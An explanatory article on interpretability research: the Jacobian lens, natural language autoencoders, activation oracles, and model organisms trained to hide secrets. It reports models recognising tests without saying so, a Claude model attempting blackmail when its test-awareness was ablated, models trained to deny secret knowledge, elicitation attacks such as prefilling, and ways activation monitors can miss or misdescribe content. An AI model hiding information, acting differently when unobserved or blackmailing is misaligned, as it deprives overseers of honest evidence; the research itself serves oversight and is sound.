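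They then compared the lens with ordinary linear probes for programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. They built each probe from the difference between average activations for texts with and without the property, and removed its J-space component so that the probe and the lens would measure different things. There were 24 texts for each property.

Either the lens or the probe could respond while the other showed little change. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens, but the probe for Python stayed close to its usual value. A sentence that really was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's list of words.

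The lens and a probe can therefore each find information that the other misses. The lens needs no labelled sentences, but in this case it would not have found the tense. Its readout can also include a property that the model represents but that does not describe the input.

### How much of the effect goes through the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more to the model's answers than the rest of its activations. They took the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

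They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for the item it had chosen with the direction for another item. When they swapped "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

A second experiment used 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the spider in the question about legs. A probe for each intermediate was made by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. These probes were also split, and the J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

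| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: expected new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held at their ordinary values | 0% | 6% |

The last row helps to explain the one above it. When the researchers changed only the remainder, later layers could still work out the new concept and write it into the J-space. Blocking this step removed most or all of the effect. So information can start outside the J-space and affect the answer only after a later layer writes it into the J-space.

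Lens directions are, by construction, the ones that make a model say particular words, so they should be good at changing what it names. This makes the first column less surprising. In that experiment the researchers also rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The gap between 59% and 5% therefore shows how strongly the model responds to changes of equal size, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

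The two-step questions are better evidence because the model never has to say the intermediate word. Swaps of intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. On a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swapping lens directions produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

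Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for related facts. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail where the original word was weak in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens.

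The researchers removed the J-space by deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. On maths problems, the model kept much more of its accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing down the steps seems to reduce the model's need to hold them internally, which somewhat supports METR's view that written reasoning is most informative on tasks a model cannot do without it.

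### Is this like blindsight?

Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around the *global workspace theory*, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. In this theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared system that many specialised parts of the brain can access, including those that produce speech. Most other processing does not reach this system. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-break experiment with blindsight because in both cases information guides behaviour but is not in a form that could be reported.

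The comparison with blindsight is partly right, but the line-break experiment lacks the condition's most striking feature, which is that patients deny seeing a stimulus when asked about it. The paper acknowledges that the model could report the length of a line when asked.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares continuing the Spanish passage to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar, which is a better human parallel. Speakers who are not thinking about verb tense don't mention it because no one has asked, but they can usually name the tense if someone does.

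The language swap is closer to the effects of brain damage. An intervention left the model able to write Spanish but made it misidentify the language. The model gave a definite wrong answer, much as patient DF misreported a slot's angle, whereas a blindsight patient might say they knew nothing. The researchers tested the two behaviours in separate runs, so they did not observe the model writing Spanish and calling it French in the same run.

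Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a test on patient GY, who often chose the location of a pattern when told to avoid it. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a similar test. The model received a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In that example, it then had to name either the country described or a different one. The experiment used 63 such items on which the model could normally do both.

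Deleting the implied concept's lens direction between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept. But when told to name something else, the model produced the forbidden word about five times as often as before. Deleting the direction between layers 75 and 92 made the word less likely under both instructions. Deleting the direction for a different concept in the same category had a much smaller effect on the model's ability to avoid the word, so general damage to the model does not fully explain the result.

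Dehaene and Naccache compare the role of the earlier layers with that of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing a habitual response. But Phillips's objection to the experiment on GY could also apply here. The deletion may have left a weakened signal that was strong enough for the model to name France but too weak for it to avoid France reliably. The experiment shows that avoiding France depends more on this direction than naming it does, but not that the two tasks use different information.

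When a model omits something, it matters in practice whether a different prompt would bring it out. A different prompt did bring out the line count. Dehaene and Naccache mention a case from earlier work at Anthropic in which asking was not enough, because a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. That looks more like a lack of access than a badly chosen question, although another form of question might still work.

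The researchers also cite the 1995 Ebbinghaus experiment as a human case in which action and report differ. Later grasping studies have given conflicting results, so the experiment is a weak basis for the comparison. The language-swap result does not depend on it, because the researchers measured both action and report in the model.

### What the lens can miss

Anthropic invited several researchers to assess the work, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects their replies. These include one by Dehaene and Naccache, one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Othello study.

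Much of the criticism concerns how the lens selects directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that some middle layers amplify lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and took this as a sign that the J-space distributes information widely through the network. Butlin and colleagues point out that a method based on effects on output would be expected to select influential directions, which might have little else in common. They accept that the model has a set of specially accessible representations but are still unsure whether these form one connected system. That question matters for the analogy with human consciousness, but much less for finding out whether a particular word affects an answer.

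The lens also has a limited vocabulary, since it has one direction for each token. It can show "black" where the concept is "blackmail", and "phot" where it is "photosynthesis". Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, which no single token distinguishes. Even when the lens shows the right words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show how they relate, for example that the spider has eight legs.

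Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that naturally led up to the word, then averaged the model's activations just before it would appear. They corrected this average for the overall mean and spread of activations and used the result as the word's direction. Unlike the original lens, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. Swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But someone still has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

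The lens may also miss information because the model is not focusing on it. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, even with the middle and later layers pooled. The other words may still have been available to the model, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions.

In roughly the first third of the layers, readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers hold little that the model could express in words, or the averaged Jacobian cannot read it that far from the output. To look for a change that did not depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs halfway between two countries, using the mixture

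$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two names. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, the activations stayed near one country and then switched abruptly. This is the depth at which readouts begin to make sense, so the boundary probably reflects a real change in the model. It does not settle whether the earlier layers contain reportable information in a form the lens cannot read.

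The distinction between deliberate and automatic tasks is less secure. Detecting a French sentence in a Spanish passage did not depend on the J-space, but many people would have to pay attention to do it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not always match intuition, and suggest that a task could count as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so a tester could not use the label to predict which tasks bypass it. The paper offers no general way to make that prediction.

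Nanda adds that imprecise lens directions are a bigger problem for interventions than for reading. Deleting a direction may remove only part of a concept, and pushing along it also adds any error it contains. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a swap that has no effect. In the language experiment, the same swap did reliably change other answers, but the model might need less of the original signal to continue in Spanish than to name the language.

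### A replication on an open model

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights, so the main findings are probably not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's training methods. However, Nanda suspects that some of the finer claims about the J-space have other explanations or will not hold in other models.

In a new, preliminary result from the replication, the lens showed Chinese tokens for phrases like "what does this mean" while Qwen processed ambiguous sentences. These tokens seemed to affect how the model handled the sentences. They describe what the model is doing with the text rather than the text's subject, so a tester who looked only for words about the subject would miss them.

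Nanda is not surprised that a model would have a shared store of this kind. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it has computed which ones it will need. Representing a fact in one consistent direction is efficient if many later computations may use it. This is less useful when only one computation uses the fact, so the lens is likely to miss information with a single, narrow use.

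Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic about the parallel with the brain and call the work a landmark in consciousness research. They also list important differences. In the brain, feedback loops sustain the contents of the workspace, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers and can feed it back only by writing tokens. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting an experiment in which people or animals learn to link two events separated by a delay. Jack Lindsey, one of Gurnee's co-authors, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that deleting the J-space impairs the model's prediction of the last word when the gap between the two words is long, but not when they are adjacent. If this holds up, testers would have another way to tell when a model depends on information the lens can read.

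### Well-practised behaviour

The lens can reveal assessments that a model leaves out of its answer. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its reply, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. On its own, this shows only that the activations disposed the model towards those words, not that they caused it to ignore the results.

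An intervention provided that kind of evidence in another case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Before the intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its recognition of the test therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

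Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the lens alone to detect harmful behaviour. A plan may depend on a concept that has no single-token name. Training could also reinforce a harmful behaviour so thoroughly that the model carries it out without using the J-space, just as it breaks lines at the right width while no number appears in the lens. The researchers could easily reveal the count because they knew to ask for it. A tester may not know what to ask about a harmful habit, and a model trained to conceal the habit may not answer truthfully.

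## Turning activations into written descriptions

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for, so it is little help to a tester who doesn't know what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations in English without needing a question to guide it. They used it to trace why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began its reply, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

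### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can also find information nobody was looking for, but its short list of active directions only approximates the activation. The full activation is $h = Dz + e$, where $Dz$ is the weighted sum of those directions and $e$ is the remainder, which the list doesn't describe.

Weak components tend to end up in the remainder. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to the rest of the dictionary. If training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of weight, the best weight $z$ for that direction minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

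$$z = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the list omits the direction, even if the model's behaviour depends heavily on it. The dictionary may also have no direction for a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder uses English text in place of the dictionary. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation $h$ in place of one token's input vector, and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared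 distance between the two,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

after scaling all activations to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

Unmodified copies can't start this process, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many texts and list the features a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The first descriptions therefore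 imitate guesses that Claude made from the text without seeing the activations.

Nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ requires readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, training also penalises the verbalizer for moving away from its style after the warm start. In simplified form, it maximises

$$-\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_0\big),$$

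where KL measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token (AV) have moved from those it had after the warm start ($\mathrm{AV}_0$), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To check for a private code between the two models, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of what the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

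The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from $\bar h$ and 0.15 from the reconstruction, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone usually gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8. These figures are for a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through each model. A description takes about 500 tokens to write, so researchers can usually afford to read only a sample of the positions in a long conversation.

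### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the question and, after the oracle's second layer, added one activation $v$ at each of them:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and the formula scales $v$ to the same length.

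The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions hidden from the oracle, such as what tone the assistant had to take. Others were yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might succeed by working out the surrounding text from the activation and then answering from that text. To test whether oracles could do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts the prompt could not supply, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The models themselves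 answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models could report, though the activations for a bare name may not have contained that information.

Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. If a researcher asks whether the model has inferred that a user is Russian, an oracle could answer yes simply because the question suggests it. An autoencoder writes its description without being asked a question, so a mention of Russian there is stronger evidence. An oracle is more useful once the researcher already has a suspicion to follow up.

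### Unstated awareness of being tested

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so developers count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. This count can fall even when awareness does not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but when asked afterwards it identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5%. However, the question may lead the model to recognise a test it had not noticed while working.

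Descriptions of activations from the run itself avoid that problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, these descriptions indicated that the model was aware it was being tested. The model never mentioned this awareness itself in the destructive-coding test. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

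Each of these percentages is a share of whole transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. If descriptions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would flag about 26% of transcripts, since $1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$. The 26% figure is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with rates for other transcripts sampled in the same way. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts that were not tests, and both were conversations about designing tests.

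Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have. Of 16 tests, 10 had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Adding a direction associated with testing to the activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a question from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been noise.

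These checks make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that represented only an artificial prompt or a familiar benchmark format would probably give the same results. For instance, the grader counted a description that mentioned the SWE-bench task format as awareness, but a model could recognise the format without concluding anything about its own situation. The checks also don't show whether the awareness affected behaviour. The ablation in the previous section is better evidence of that, since deleting words such as "fictional" made blackmail more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

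The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, it found awareness in fewer transcripts than reading the model's written reasoning did. This is partly because fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions also failed to mention testing right next to the words in which the model said it was being tested.

Donnelly and colleagues made such misses easier to count by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being tested, the symbol appeared in less than 1%. They then used other tools to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUROC for the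 best version of each tool (0.5 is chance).

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (made to study awareness of tests) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (also for studying awareness of tests) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No tool worked on all four sets, even though Donnelly and colleagues chose the best version of each tool after seeing the scores. They did not try a natural language autoencoder. The symbol appeared mostly with exam-like formats and rarely on safety tests, so the experiment provides more evidence about recognising an exam than about suspecting a trap.

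### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description contains two claims, that the activation is typical of words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the words, deleting the claim about bad news doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstructed vector. The score measures how close that vector is to the original activation, not whether the claim is true.

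Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be reversed, such as a rule that exchanges certain true claims for false ones. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor reverse it before reading. Then

$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = \mathrm{AR}(z),$$

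so every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the text now reads the false claims. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a code, and the warm start and the penalty make an extreme one unlikely.

Something similar happened in an experiment that Denamganaï cites. Researchers warm-started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false descriptions. After full training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps a lot with reconstruction. The model was small and the standard autoencoder was also very inaccurate, so these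 percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. Still, the result is strong evidence that reconstruction can be good even when nearly all the claims in the descriptions are wrong.

### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

The best evidence that descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break between them, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

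$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when the autoencoder was applied to a better layer.

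The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoids. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This made odd answers more common, while a change in a random direction had less effect. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it must have worked through something like the model's treatment of the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

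Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. In their view, the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and only the model's changed behaviour shows what that region does. This is right, so the evidence comes from the intervention. The edits also don't show whether the original description was true. A vector that means "penalty rather than reward" might push the model towards odd numbers even if the original activation had little to do with rewards. A useful control would be to make the same kind of edit to a claim known to be false and see whether the model's behaviour changes as much.

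Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are missing exactly where people most want to use these tools, because nobody knows the true goals of a model suspected of hiding them. That seems too pessimistic, because a claim about what an activation does predicts the effect of changing it, and a researcher can test that prediction without knowing the model's goals. They suggest such a test themselves, in which the researcher edits the claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and checks whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. They would also report claims about what an activation does separately from words that merely identify it, and mark untested claims as hypotheses.

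### Invented content

The descriptions contain many false claims, even about the text the model was reading. For the carrot couplet, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. The errors are often related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. They sensibly read descriptions for recurring themes, but they could check these patterns only on claims about the text, so nobody knows whether the patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

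The reconstructor is a weak test of whether a claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were noisy. False claims on the right subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

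Denamganaï measured how much a reader could learn despite these errors. For each of about 90 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of it, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge model read the autoencoder's description and tried to pick out the true account. Its *gain* is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where the score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, and the floor is the score with descriptions from the wrong conversations. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With a floor of 0.60, a gain of 12% means a score of about 0.65. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. Yet for Qwen, readers of the descriptions gained 58% to 74% when they only had to tell which conversation an account came from. The descriptions were good at identifying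 a conversation but poor at separating true details from false ones. An activation oracle's answer to a general request did little better, with a gain of 19%.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a reward from a judge that checked them against the text. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the reward does not directly discourage false claims about the model's reasoning.

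### Lost content

Descriptions can reveal information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book, with each question worded 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. But descriptions also leave things out, and a reader can't check an omission against the text as they can an invented quotation.

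An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. The J-space component mattered a lot for two-step questions but makes up at most 10% of the variance, so an autoencoder could in principle miss all of it and still have an FVE of 0.9.

Information may also be in a layer the autoencoder doesn't read. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for models with certain secret words, it revealed the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. A version that received 28 layers at once did better on these models. More training does not reliably help. All their measures improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. The verbalizer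 may have dropped this information to include details that helped reconstruction more.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked models survey questions with and without pressure towards one answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. From the descriptions, a simple text classifier could predict the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and often the direction of the pressure too. But it could barely predict whether the pressure had changed the answer, scoring 0.58 to 0.60, and this omission matters for oversight. For one kind of pressure on Qwen, a linear probe on the same activations scored 0.86, so the activations held information that the descriptions lacked. The gap was much smaller for another kind, where the probe scored 0.68 and the classifier 0.60.

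Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training probably did little to reward the verbalizer for reporting whether the pressure had worked. Denamganaï found a similar gap for hints in multiple-choice questions. A probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but readers learned little about this from the descriptions.

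Bazzani and Mossing found that neither better autoencoders nor longer training helped in their test of misleading hints. They suggest another explanation, which is that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite the CHIVE experiments, where tools that read activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than was possible from the transcript alone. Sood and Denamganaï's probes show that this can't explain every omission. Training a probe on the same activations is a good way to tell the two explanations apart, but someone first has to think of the question the probe should answer.

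## Scoring search methods on models whose secrets are known

To measure how often a search method misses something, researchers need to know what there was to find, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. So they train a *model organism*, a model with a particular secret or habit, and give it to a searcher who doesn't know what they planted. The share of secrets found over many such trials estimates the method's sensitivity, at least for secrets of that kind.

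The researchers have to decide beforehand how much to tell the searcher, because one who knows that the secret is the user's gender will be right half the time by guessing, while one who knows nothing may never think of gender. They should also decide beforehand how many guesses count and how close a guess must be, and use the same searcher without the tool as the baseline. They have to check that the model uses the secret, because otherwise a failure to find it isn't a miss. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the model should keep its general abilities, since a damaged model is a poor guide to capable ones.

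### A word, a gender and a hidden instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. For the *taboo* secret, they trained a model on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word, such as "gold", and the user tries to guess it. The word never appears, so the model has to infer it. They used another 150 examples to train the model not to reveal the word.

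For the second secret, the researchers used 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. For example, one model learned to answer a question about how much iron to eat with 18 mg, the amount for most women under 50, and another learned to answer with 8 mg, the amount for men. Further examples taught the models to say they could not tell the user's gender. The taboo and gender models were both versions of Gemma 2 9B.

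The third secret was in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B received an ordinary question along with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model learned to follow such instructions from about 43,000 examples, and learned not to reveal them from 5,000.

On tasks that required the secrets, the trained models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret. The trained models therefore had the information and could use it.

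The searcher was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. For instructions, another model scored the best guess from 0 to 100 by how close its meaning was to the real instruction. The baseline searcher was given only one prompt and the reply, while the others were also given a readout from the activations of the model with the secret. The table gives the results for ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint.

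| Added to the prompt and reply | Taboo word (% correct) | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Words closest to the activation | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder, words | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

The baseline for the taboo word is high because good hints reveal it. Every readout helped with the word and the gender, but two made guesses about the instruction worse. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readouts from the original models. These control readouts never raised a score by more than 4 points, and they lowered the taboo word score to between 9% and 30%. The useful information therefore came from the training that gave the models their secrets, not from the text of the prompt.

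The researchers also tried to make the models confess with prompts that asked for the secret directly, which let them compare the readouts with several attacks. In *prefilling*, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another attack has the model write the user's next message, in case it learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. A third fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets. They also added random noise to the activations and made the model's choice of words more random.

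| Method | Taboo word (% correct) | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words closest to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
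| More random choice of words | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Examples of revealed secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Prefilling with noise | 4.7 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
| Writing the user's message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Prefilling the model's reply and having it write the user's message both revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time, without access to activations. None of the methods reliably revealed the taboo word, although three of the readouts had exposed it more than 80% of the time while the model was giving hints. Cywiński and colleagues think the word was present in the activations during only some of the refusals, because a model can refuse without drawing on its secret. Testers should therefore read activations while the model is doing something that needs the information. Prefilling worked better on the taboo models when the prompt asked for the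 word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

### AuditBench

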